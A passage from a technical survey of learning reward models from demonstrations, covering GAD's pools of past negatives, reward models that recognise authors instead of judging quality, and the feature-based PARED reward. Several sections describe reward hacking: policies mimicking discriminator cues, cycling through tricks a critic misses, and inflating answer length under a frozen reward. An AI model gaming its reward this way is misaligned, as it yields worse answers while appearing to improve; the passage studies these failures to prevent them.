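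## Persistent negatives: keeping the model's older outputs as bad examples

GAD trains its discriminator only on the student's latest answers, so the reward shifts after every update, and mistakes the student has stopped making drop out of the discriminator's training data. If the discriminator then stops penalizing those mistakes, the student can make them again and score well. In September 2026 Ma and colleagues proposed keeping some of the student's earlier answers as negative samples. Students trained this way scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher on average than students trained with GAD.

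### How a mistake can come back

Ma and colleagues describe a prompt with three kinds of answer: a correct one, a made-up one and an unhelpful refusal. The invented percentages below show what can go wrong. The student used to make up half its answers and now mostly refuses. The last two columns give the ideal reward, the log density ratio.

| Answer | Demonstrator | Student before | Student now | Reward from new negatives | Reward from half old, half new |
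|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Made up | 10% | 50% | 2% | 1.61 | −0.96 |
| Refusal | 10% | 10% | 58% | −1.76 | −1.22 |

With only new negatives, the made-up answer earns the highest reward, because the student now writes it less often than the demonstrator does. Training then pushes the student back towards making things up, and a later discriminator has to push it away again. Keeping the student's old answers as negatives gives the correct answer the highest reward instead.

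### How the method works

The method keeps GAD's training cycle but changes what the discriminator trains on. In each step, half of its 256 comparisons are new and half are sampled at random from a pool of past comparisons. The new comparisons then replace the oldest ones in the pool, which holds 4,096. GRPO still trains the student only on new answers, so old answers influence the student only through the discriminator's scores.

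Each pool entry keeps the prompt, the demonstration and the student's answer together, so the discriminator always compares an old answer with the demonstration for the same prompt. Pooled comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator gets as much training as in GAD.

By Ma and colleagues' count, the pool's 4,096 comparisons cover only 16 of the 748 training steps in the adversarial phase. If the student stops making a mistake for 50 steps, the pool no longer contains examples of it. The student also changes little in 16 steps, so most pooled answers probably look much like its current ones. The method may therefore help more by reducing the influence of quirks in single batches than by preserving examples of old mistakes.

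### What mixing does to the reward

In the earlier example with two kinds of answer, the demonstrator writes A 80% of the time and the student 20%, which gives a reward gap of 2.77. Ma and colleagues add a pool in which A makes up half of the answers. Drawing half the negatives from the pool raises A's share among them to 35%, and the gap becomes

log [ (0.8 / 0.35) / (0.2 / 0.65) ] = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01.

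They see the lower figure as protection against overreacting to one unusual batch. But mixing weakens the reward only when the student has got worse, as in this example, where it fell from 50% A to 20%. If it had improved from 20% to 50%, the mixture would still contain 35% A and the gap would still be 2.01, but new negatives alone would give 1.39, so mixing would strengthen the reward.

Keeping older outputs can also push the student past the demonstrator. When 80% of the student's answers are A but the pool is still at 50%, the gap is 0.77 instead of zero. This doesn't last with a short pool, which soon fills with the student's newer answers. A pool that stayed at 50% forever would favour A even if the student wrote only A.

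When a group contains only two kinds of answer, the size of the gap between their scores doesn't affect GRPO, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group. In a group with two A's and six B's, each A counts as 1.73 and each B as −0.58, whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. Mixing matters only when it changes the order or relative spacing of three or more scores, as in the example with made-up answers. To see whether this happens in practice, Ma and colleagues had one final discriminator from each method score the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means identical orderings, so the two rewards mostly agreed but sometimes ranked answers differently.

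### The bias–variance condition

Old negatives make the discriminator aim at a slightly wrong target, but they may also make its estimates steadier. Ma and colleagues express this trade-off as

error with new negatives = V_new,
error with the pool = V_pool + B².

Here V is the variance of the learned reward between training runs, and B is the bias that the old negatives introduce. The pool reduces the error if it lowers the variance by more than B². In the two-answer example, the bias in the gap is 0.77, so B² is 0.59. If the gap estimated from new negatives had a standard deviation of 1, the pool would have to bring it below 0.64 to reduce the error.

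The result depends on two assumptions that the experiments don't test. The first is that a discriminator trained on new negatives is right on average. This is doubtful because GAD never retrains its discriminator from scratch, so the weights still reflect earlier negatives. The second is that the pool lowers the variance enough, which isn't guaranteed when the number of comparisons per step stays the same. The formula also treats the reward from new negatives as correct, so any memory of old failures counts as an error. This means the formula can explain why smoothing would help, but it can't explain any benefit from remembering old failures.

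A simpler result does support keeping old outputs as negatives. If half the comparisons in a batch use old outputs, the batch's average loss is at least half the average loss on those old comparisons, because loss can't be negative. A discriminator therefore can't have a low average loss overall if it does badly on the old comparisons. For example, if its average loss on the batch is 0.1, its average loss on the old comparisons is at most 0.2.

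### Results against GAD

Ma and colleagues tested the pool alongside their re-run of GAD, with the same two students, three random seeds and three judge models. They paired each GAD run with a run that added the pool and used the same starting checkpoint and data order. The table gives averages over the four test sets: 479 prompts from LMSYS, 500 from Dolly, 252 from SelfInst and 80 from Vicuna. The gains are calculated from unrounded averages.

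| Student | Judge | SFT | GAD | With the pool | Gain over GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

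The gains are small but useful. If the reference answer gets an 8 out of 10, the gain in the first row is a little over a third of a point. For the Qwen student, adding the pool to GAD helped at least as much as switching from SFT to GAD. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

The pool won all 24 comparisons (two students, three judges and four test sets), by 0.7 to 3.3 points, but these comparisons are far from independent. The three judges graded the same answers, so a lucky training run would raise all their scores, and a bias they share would be counted three times. The same trained students were also used on all four test sets. The number of separate training runs is a better guide to the strength of the evidence, and there were only six pairs. Even if the pool had won in all six, chance alone would produce that once in 64 tries,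 compared with about once in 17 million for 24 independent comparisons. Ma and colleagues accept that the comparisons are correlated and treat the agreement as a sign of robustness.

The discriminator's accuracy on new pairs, measured just before each update, fell below 50% six times in 748 updates with GAD and once with the pool. Its lowest accuracy was 41% with GAD and 46% with the pool. These figures are weak evidence that stability caused the higher scores, because they come from one run of each method and such dips were rare even with GAD.

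### Longer memories and other tests

Ten months earlier, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, had tested keeping old answers for much longer. In their method, a single language model both writes answers and acts as a critic, which reasons about two answers and then picks out the demonstration or declares a tie. Half of the critic's comparisons use answers from a store of all the policy's past outputs. Without the store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT's 35.7%. The critic's reward also began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic called every pair a tie. Cai and colleagues concluded that the policy had been cycling through tricks that the critic no longer detected. Accuracy was measured by an automatic check, so a judge model's biases can't explain the difference.

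Singh, Vaddina and Birru (2025), in *ORPO-Distill*, compared different negatives without a reward model. They trained each student model directly to prefer a teacher's correct solutions to its own incorrect ones. The table shows average accuracy on five question sets.

| Source of incorrect solutions | TinyLlama 1.1B | InternLM 2.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Latest student | 39.0 | 50.5 |
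| Half from each | 43.2 | 55.8 |

Using only the latest student's mistakes as negatives was worst for both models. Singh and colleagues suggest that these mistakes had become too similar to one another. They used known correct answers to discard any student solution that was right, which isn't possible for open-ended advice. On medical questions, the InternLM student reached 41.7% accuracy with the teacher's incorrect solutions as negatives and 49.3% with the initial student's mistakes, so it seems to help if the negatives are errors the student actually makes.

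Older data helps preference-trained reward models too. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling, reward training and reinforcement learning, with a large reward model in place of human labelers. Training on the labels from every round so far worked much better than alternatives such as using only the newest labels. But by the last round this meant four times as much data, whereas Ma and colleagues kept the amount fixed.

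### Choosing where the bad examples come from

Developers can also take negatives from a weaker model, or damage good answers on purpose.

| Source of negatives | What it teaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | The broad difference between untrained answers and demonstrations | The pairs become too easy, and the reward is unreliable for answers the policy learns to write later |
| Current policy | What still separates the policy from the demonstrator | Old mistakes drop out, and more of the negatives are as good as the demonstrations |
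| Past policies | To keep penalizing mistakes the policy used to make | The reward goes on correcting faults that the policy has already fixed |
| Weaker models | The general direction from less able to more able | The weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, and its errors may not be the policy's |
| Corrupted demonstrations | To notice one chosen kind of error | The reward model learns to spot the editing and misses natural errors |

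Geng and colleagues tested negatives from a weaker model by using DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. It therefore mattered which model's answers were preferred, but the gain was small. Because the test used DPO, it provides little evidence about training a separate reward model.

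*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) made bad examples by corrupting demonstrations. It replaced the digits in each step of correct solutions to grade-school math problems with random ones, then used DPO to train an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model to prefer the original steps. Accuracy on new problems rose from 55.4% after SFT to 58.9%, and on a harder set of algebra problems from 30.7% to 35.0%. Scores on science questions barely changed. Replacing digits at random is an easy way to produce answers that are almost certainly wrong, but it doesn't give the model examples of reasoning errors that leave the arithmetic intact.

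Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using language models to insert errors into fine-tuning answers, then using the edited answers as rejected answers for a model that reads images. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a similar model, warns that reward models trained on pairs of original and edited answers often generalize poorly because they learn the patterns that distinguish the two. Its developers instead sampled several answers from a model and checked them against known correct ones.

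A model can write a bad answer from scratch instead of editing a good one. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) trained a judge model on bad answers produced this way, and the judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench. The paper's main method instead has a model write a good answer to a slightly different question. That answer is fluent and sensible but doesn't address the original prompt, so the judge can't reject it just for being badly written.

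Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model on pairs of original and edited tutoring replies. Claude Sonnet 4 made good replies worse in chosen ways, such as giving away the answer, and made flawed replies better. A reward model with half a billion parameters, trained only on these pairs, agreed with human preferences 69% of the time, compared with 68% for training on pairs ranked by human ratings of each reply. Adding either of two groups of edited pairs to the rated pairs gave the best result, 74%. In both groups, the negative was an existing flawed reply and the preferred reply was Claude's improved version.

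## Recognising the author instead of judging quality

In most of the training pairs described so far, the winner and the loser have different authors, so a reward model can bring its loss close to zero just by telling the authors apart. Researchers often cite this risk, but few have measured it in a reward model learned from demonstrations, so much of the evidence comes from related kinds of training.

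### Perfect on the training pairs, useless on the policy's answers

Suppose every demonstration opens by restating the question, the policy never does this, and the reward model learns to add 6 points for it. The reward model now gets every training pair right, with a loss of about 0.0025. The gradient has also shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.0025, so the model learns about correctness from each pair at roughly one two-hundredth of the original rate. When the policy writes eight answers to a new prompt, none restates the question, so none gets the 6 points. Their ranking depends on the little the reward model learned before it learned the shortcut.

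Length and formatting can do more damage because they vary among the policy's own answers. If demonstrations are usually longer than the policy's answers, best-of-N will pick the longest candidate. That is worse than choosing at random if the policy tends to give longer answers when it is uncertain. Sun and van der Schaar, who call such differences between authors heterogeneity, saw selection get worse in this way.

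A reward model that recognises the author can also judge quality. Suppose it gives the demonstrator's good answers 4 points and poor ones 3, and the policy's good answers 1 point and poor ones 0. Authorship counts three times as much as quality, but the model still ranks the policy's answers correctly because none of them gets the 3 points for authorship. Best-of-N would therefore work well. Reinforcement learning might not, since the policy could gain up to 3 points by picking up the demonstrator's mannerisms and only 1 by improving its answers. Near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs doesn't show whether a reward model also judges quality.

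### How easily a classifier can identify the author

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, had written an answer. After training on 10,000 answers from each chatbot, it correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Several of the demonstration sets in earlier sections are at least that large.

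Removing obvious clues such as length and formatting reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy in telling four smaller open models apart fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Shuffling the words of each answer made little difference, which means that much of the signal is in the vocabulary. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another language model had rephrased the answers, which suggests that models differ in what they mention as well.

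Taking both answers from closely related models doesn't stop a classifier from recognising the author either. The classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from the instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time. Sun and van der Schaar prefer to pair the SFT policy with the initial model, which is a similar pairing, so a classifier can probably tell those two apart as well.

Answers by a single model were much harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues changed only the sampling method, accuracy was at most 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model that correctly ranks two answers by the same policy is therefore unlikely to rely on authorship alone.

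### Safety training on pairs with different authors

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied how the choice of authors affects safety. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data. They then used several methods to build sets of preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, and trained each model on each set with DPO. They gave the models 100 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o rated 5 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows this rate for two of the models and the average over all six.

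| Winner | Loser | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Model's own answer | 64 | 68 | 56.5 |
| Larger open model's answer | Model's own answer | 50 | 68 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own answer | 56 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Best of six similar-sized models' answers | Worst of the same answers | 26 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Original human-labeled pairs | Original human-labeled pairs | 27 | 41 | 25.7 |
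| Best of 11 models' answers | Worst of the same answers | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of its own answers | 16 | 29 | 14.3 |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers where the table lists them. The first three recipes always make the model's own answer the loser, without comparing it with the winner, and they did far worse than the rest.

To measure how separable the pairs were, the team trained a linear classifier to tell winners from losers. When the winners were GPT-4o's answers, the classifier scored nearly all winners close to 1 and nearly all losers close to 0. When both answers came from the model itself, the scores overlapped. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell almost to zero within the first few steps. Across all the models and recipes, attack rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately separable. Wang and colleagues conclude that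 very separable pairs let a model learn superficial cues, while pairs too hard to separate contain little information about safety.

However, the comparison between GPT-4o's answers and the model's own changes both who wrote the winner and whether it was chosen by source or by a reward model. When a reward model judged the answers in both cases, the average attack rate was 22.2% with answers from 11 models and 14.3% with answers from one. Most of the improvement, from about 54% to 22%, came when a reward model replaced the source labels, while the answers still came from 11 models. The results are therefore stronger evidence against labeling by source than against mixing authors.

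Wrong labels could also explain part of the harm, even if there were no stylistic shortcut. The models had already received safety training, so some of their own answers were presumably proper refusals. Always labelling a model's own answer as the worse one would train the model to refuse less often.

The team tried to find the shortcut by removing possible cues from the pairs with human-chosen winners. The attack rate was 51% before any changes, 49% after matching the average length of winners and losers, 60% after stripping formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, differences of this size could easily be chance. None of the controls clearly lowered the rate, which fits the finding that authors stay recognizable without length and formatting cues, but fits the wrong-label explanation equally well.

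Scores on five general benchmarks hardly depended on the recipe. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice and may be insensitive to this kind of training, but the students in SODA also did well in chat after DPO on similar pairs. The harm may be largest in safety, where a good answer can be a short refusal unlike the usual demonstration. Because DPO trains no separate reward model, the study doesn't show how well a reward model fitted to the same pairs would rank answers.

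### Authorship cues in preference-trained reward models

Preference labels reduce the dependence on authorship but don't remove it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu, using eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did. Since all the reward models scored the same answers, differences in the answers' quality can't explain this. The tendency remained when the comparison separated reward models by training data.

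Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured sensitivity to style more finely. They calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under a particular language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this measure with the scores of five preference-trained reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. They didn't hold quality fixed, so some of the correlation may arise because answers typical of a good model are better.

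Fein and colleagues reduced several simpler biases, including length bias, by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. They argue that sensitivity to a model's style is too entangled with content to be removed this way. If they are right, source detection will be hard to remove from a finished reward model, and choosing better training pairs is the safer remedy.

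The same cues can distort the tests of these methods. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to score answers from their own families higher, whereas Llama and Mistral judges do not. The effect can be small. When *Feedback Forensics* (2025) replaced a Gemini annotator with a Claude one, its measures of Gemini and Claude models' personality traits shifted by only about 0.02 on average. But even a modest family bias could matter for GAD's results, because GPT-4o judged students that had learned to imitate GPT-5-Chat, and GAD's advantage over SFT was often only one or two points.

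### Author recognition as preparation for preference labels

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train a reward model to recognize authors on purpose. Their method, POLAR, scores a candidate answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt. In the first stage, one language model writes two texts, a₁ and a₂, and a different model writes b. The reward model learns that a₂ belongs with a₁ and b does not:

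loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) ).

The texts come from 184 models and training checkpoints. The larger reward model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of this text. In the second stage, people rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1 supplies the reference answer.

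Author recognition is more promising in POLAR than in a contest between one demonstrator and one policy. A discriminator with a single demonstrator can memorize that demonstrator's habits. In POLAR, any of the 184 sources can be the target, so the reward model has to compare the two texts it receives. Models differ in ability as well as mannerisms, and recognizing which of them wrote a solution may require noticing that only some can do the algebra. The reward model then learns from human rankings which of these differences matter.

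The results support using author recognition to prepare a reward model for training on preference labels. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning with different reward models.

| Reward model's training | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Preference labels, without reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
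| Preference labels, with reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Author recognition, then preference labels with reference answers | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Author recognition added about 3.2 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger one. The policy scored 56.4 after SFT on the same reference answers, so the gain didn't come simply from seeing good answers. POLAR's larger reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy from 47.4 to 56.3, while a preference-trained reward model with 72 billion parameters raised it to 49.6.

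Author recognition alone gave mediocre accuracy in ranking answers. Given the best answer as a reference, the 1.8-billion-parameter model ranked the second-best answer above the third-best 66.3% of the time before training on any human rankings, and 74.0% afterwards. Scoring each answer by its similarity to the reference, using an OpenAI embedding model, gave 65.5%. Dou and colleagues made this comparison on preference data only, so it doesn't show how well a policy would perform if trained on the author-recognition reward alone.

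Even after the human rankings, resemblance to the reference still strongly affects the score. In one example, the prompt is to count the letter r in "strawberry", and the reference gives the answer, 3, in one sentence. A correct paraphrase scored −1.3, while a sentence almost identical to the reference but with the number 2 scored −9.5, so the reward model had clearly learned more than wording. But a correct answer that first spelled out the letters scored −6.5, about 5 points below the paraphrase and only 3 above the wrong answer.

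The human rankings may also contain authorship cues. In the main description of POLAR, one policy writes all three answers, but the appendix describes adding an answer from a leading model to two existing ones for most prompts. POLAR suggests that a reward model can learn useful distinctions from authorship if the authors are varied enough, but that it still needs preference labels to choose among those distinctions.

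### Why fooling the discriminator is not enough

In adversarial training, when the discriminator's accuracy falls to 50%, it can no longer distinguish the policy's answers from demonstrations. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that accuracy near 50% is meaningful only if the share of correct answers also rises. In some of their runs, the learned reward increased or the discriminator's accuracy fell without a lasting improvement in the policy.

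A policy can produce this pattern by copying the features the discriminator uses without changing its own reasoning. It can also overshoot. In a test by Wiliński and colleagues, a frozen discriminator based on length and topic came to rank the policy's answers above demonstrations more than 90% of the time.

R-AIRL, the method that Fanconi and colleagues propose, scores reasoning at different levels of detail. On grade-school mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reached 70.1% accuracy with SFT. R-AIRL raised this to 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the end of each answer, but accuracy fell to 38.4% when it scored every token. A reward that is a bad training signal can still help select correct answers. When the policy trained on the every-token reward generated 16 answers per problem, choosing among them with the same reward raised its accuracy to 55.7%.

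Across all models, subjects and levels of detail, choosing the answer with the highest learned reward out of 16 beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 cases. This is much better than Sun and van der Schaar's result from demonstrations, probably because R-AIRL labels examples differently. It counts a policy's answer as a good example if its final result agrees with the demonstration's. It also damages some demonstrations, for example by changing a number, and counts them as bad examples. The good and bad examples then each include text from both the policy and the demonstrations, so authorship alone no longer predicts the label.

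Fanconi and colleagues tested this choice on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With labels based only on the source, the trained policy solved 31% of the mathematics problems, and the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18. Labelling matching policy answers as good raised these figures to 56% and 0.47. Adding damaged demonstrations left accuracy about the same but raised the reward's correlation with correctness to 0.54 and lowered its correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

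This is the clearest evidence that source labels themselves can spoil a reward learned from demonstrations. But the remedy compares final results with those in the demonstrations, which amounts to using an answer key if the demonstrations are correct. It therefore depends on checkable answers, and two good pieces of advice may have no final result to compare.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

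Four tests can help show whether a reward model has learned quality or authorship.

| Test | Result if the reward relies on authorship | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank answers by the same policy | Accuracy near or below chance | Sun and van der Schaar; Fanconi and colleagues |
| Rewrite demonstrations in the policy's style | Their scores drop although the content is the same | Apparently nobody, for a demonstration-derived reward |
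| Match the length of winners and losers | The reward ranks answers differently after retraining | Wang and colleagues, with DPO |
| Cross author with quality | Scores depend more on the author than on quality | Fanconi and colleagues, as a way to build training pairs |

Ranking answers from the same policy is the easiest test and the closest to how developers use a reward model. It still needs a measure of quality that doesn't favour the demonstrator's style, and it can't show what will happen once reinforcement learning changes the policy.

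Authors often remain recognizable after a language model has rephrased their texts, which makes rewriting difficult. A careful test would train a new classifier on the rewritten demonstrations to check whether traces of the author remain, and would ask people whether the rewriting made the answers worse. VARL, a later method that combines demonstrations with automatic tests, makes a related comparison between discriminators that read raw text and ones that read summaries.

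Differences in length can make a reward model look better or worse at judging correctness. Fein and colleagues had one Llama model write correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words, then expand the correct ones to an average of 477. An older preference-trained reward model chose between the short solutions at chance level but usually preferred an expanded correct solution to a wrong one. Without the short pairs, it would have seemed able to recognise correct solutions. Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long.

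Crossing author with quality is the most informative of the four tests because it measures both effects at once. A developer would collect good and poor answers from both the demonstrator and the policy, then compare how much the score changes with quality and with author. An automatic check can sort answers in mathematics, but people would have to judge at least a few hundred answers for open-ended advice, so even a reward model trained without preference labels would need some for this test.

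## PARED: a reward built from eight named features

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), which Wiliński and colleagues introduced in July 2026, reduces each answer to eight numbers and learns the reward from those alone. Because the reward model doesn't receive the text, it can't recognise an author by vocabulary or phrasing. The reward improved a small policy that had already gone through SFT, but it was much better at distinguishing demonstrations from model-written answers than at choosing a good answer. It also relies on grades from a judge model that was trained on human feedback.

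### From an answer to a score

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, provides two of the eight features by grading the answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Five more describe the answer's subject matter. A statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation groups words that tend to occur together into five topics, then estimates how much of the answer belongs to each. The last feature is the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

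The discriminator is a logistic classifier with 44 input terms, which are the eight features, their squares and the product of every pair. It multiplies each term by a learned weight and converts the sum into D, the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The products let it learn, for example, that demonstrations with a low helpfulness grade usually have a high harmlessness grade. The reward is log D, so an answer with D = 0.5 gets −0.69, one with D = 0.9 gets −0.11, and no answer scores above zero.

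A developer can read the weights and see what the reward favours, which is hard to do with a neural reward model. But the reward ignores whatever the features leave out. If the policy's answers match the demonstrations in the averages of all 44 terms, this discriminator can do no better than guess, however different the texts are. A false statement affects the reward only if Gemma detects it and lowers a grade.

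GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for the main experiments, although the paper's title mentions imitating humans. The model answered prompts from HH-RLHF under two sets of instructions, one for adults and one for children of about 9 to 13. For instance, the adult instructions tell it to help with bypassing parental controls, while the child instructions tell it to refuse. Each audience has its own discriminator, but a single policy serves both, with a label in its instructions indicating the audience.

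### Telling sources apart and choosing answers

Wiliński and colleagues first fitted the discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They measured the separation by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen GPT-OSS-20B answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On new prompts, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children.

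They then used the same scores to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS answers to each of 400 new prompts per audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each selected answer with another of the 16 picked at random. Excluding ties, where swapping the order changed the verdict, the selected answer won 54.1% of comparisons for adults and 62.7% for children. The 95% confidence interval for adults is 48.8% to 59.3%, so selection may not have improved the answers for adults. These results are still better than those from the rewards that Sun and van der Schaar trained on demonstrations, which picked worse answers than chance.

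The main reason for the gap is that AUC compares GPT-5.1 answers with GPT-OSS answers, whereas best-of-16 compares GPT-OSS answers with one another. AUC was 0.875 when GPT-OSS wrote the other side, but 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sides, one with the special instructions and one with neutral ones. Using the same model for both sides removed a little over half of the margin above chance.

The candidates may also have been too similar for selection to help much. Wiliński and colleagues found them rather alike, even though they came from eight different sets of instructions, some direct and some very cautious. Selection probably helped more for children because a single decision, whether to refuse, matters more there and clearly affects the harmlessness grade.

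Coarse grades could add to the problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. GPT-5 could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

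Differences between prompts made the judge look better than it was in Landesberg's test, while differences between authors did so in PARED's. But ties are probably common in PARED too, since Gemma gives only whole-number grades from 1 to 10. When two candidates get the same pair of grades, only topic and length can separate them. Asking the judge to compare answers directly can help. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, direct comparison let GPT-5 achieve 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%.

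### Training a policy on the reward

For reinforcement learning, Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 demonstrations, half for each audience, and refitted the discriminators as the policy changed. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the instruction-tuned model it started from. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the comparisons, and ties are left out. "Grades only" means reinforcement learning on the average of Gemma's two grades, without a discriminator.

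| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, adults | Qwen2.5 3B, children | Qwen2.5 3B, both | Gemma 3 4B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Grades only | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then grades only | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% | 61.8% |

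On Qwen, adding PARED to SFT raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, so the reward captured something in the demonstrations that SFT had missed. Without SFT, PARED reached only 72.1%, so it couldn't replace SFT.

The lead over DPO is less certain. DPO after SFT reached 82.0%, and the gap of 3.8 points is a little under twice its standard error, which doesn't include chance differences between training runs. PARED also used much more computation, training on about 80,000 new answers, while DPO went through the 4,000 demonstrations once, pairing each with an answer saved earlier. DPO without SFT seems to have hardly changed the model, since 344 of its 800 comparisons ended in ties. A better-tuned DPO run might therefore have narrowed the gap.

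With 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons, PARED 64.6%, and SFT followed by PARED 65.5%. Starting with SFT made little difference, probably because 500 examples are too few for SFT to learn much from, though they can be enough to fit a few dozen weights. PARED may therefore suit developers with few demonstrations, but the confidence intervals for SFT and PARED overlap slightly.

The Gemma results were weaker. SFT on GPT-5.1's answers made the 4-billion-parameter model neither better nor worse, and PARED without SFT barely improved it. PARED after SFT reached a 61.8% win rate, though nearly all of that gain came from the child audience. On UltraFeedback prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, a Qwen policy's win rate was 56.1% after SFT, 71.7% with PARED alone and 66.6% with both. Running SFT before PARED therefore helped in the Gemma case but hurt in the UltraFeedback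 one.

The reason PARED helped after SFT is also unclear. If it worked by making the policy more like the demonstrator, the gap between their features should have shrunk. Wiliński and colleagues measured that gap with a statistic that is zero when two distributions are the same. The gap fell from 0.065 to 0.020, as expected, when training started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. When training started from the SFT policy, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.024, even though the answers won more often. SFT had already brought the discriminator's AUC down to 0.52, so the discriminator could barely tell the policy's answers from the demonstrations. Some of the improvement may have come from length, since the policy's answers averaged 648 tokens by the end of training, compared with 532 for the demonstrations.

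### How a frozen reward made answers longer

Length had a much larger effect when Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once and then froze them. When training started from the SFT version of Qwen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate fell from 79.0% to 58.1%. Ye and colleagues saw a similar failure in distillation with a frozen discriminator, but theirs was a neural network, whereas PARED's weights show what went wrong.

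For adults, the weight on length was 2.57 and the weight on squared length 2.75. Length also appeared in products with the two grades, with weights of −1.78 for helpfulness and 2.68 for harmlessness. Take an answer that Gemma grades 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and suppose it grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens with no change in either grade. Ignoring the products of length and topic, the four terms change the sum inside the classifier by

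1.13 + 1.22 − 0.63 + 1.07 ≈ 2.79.

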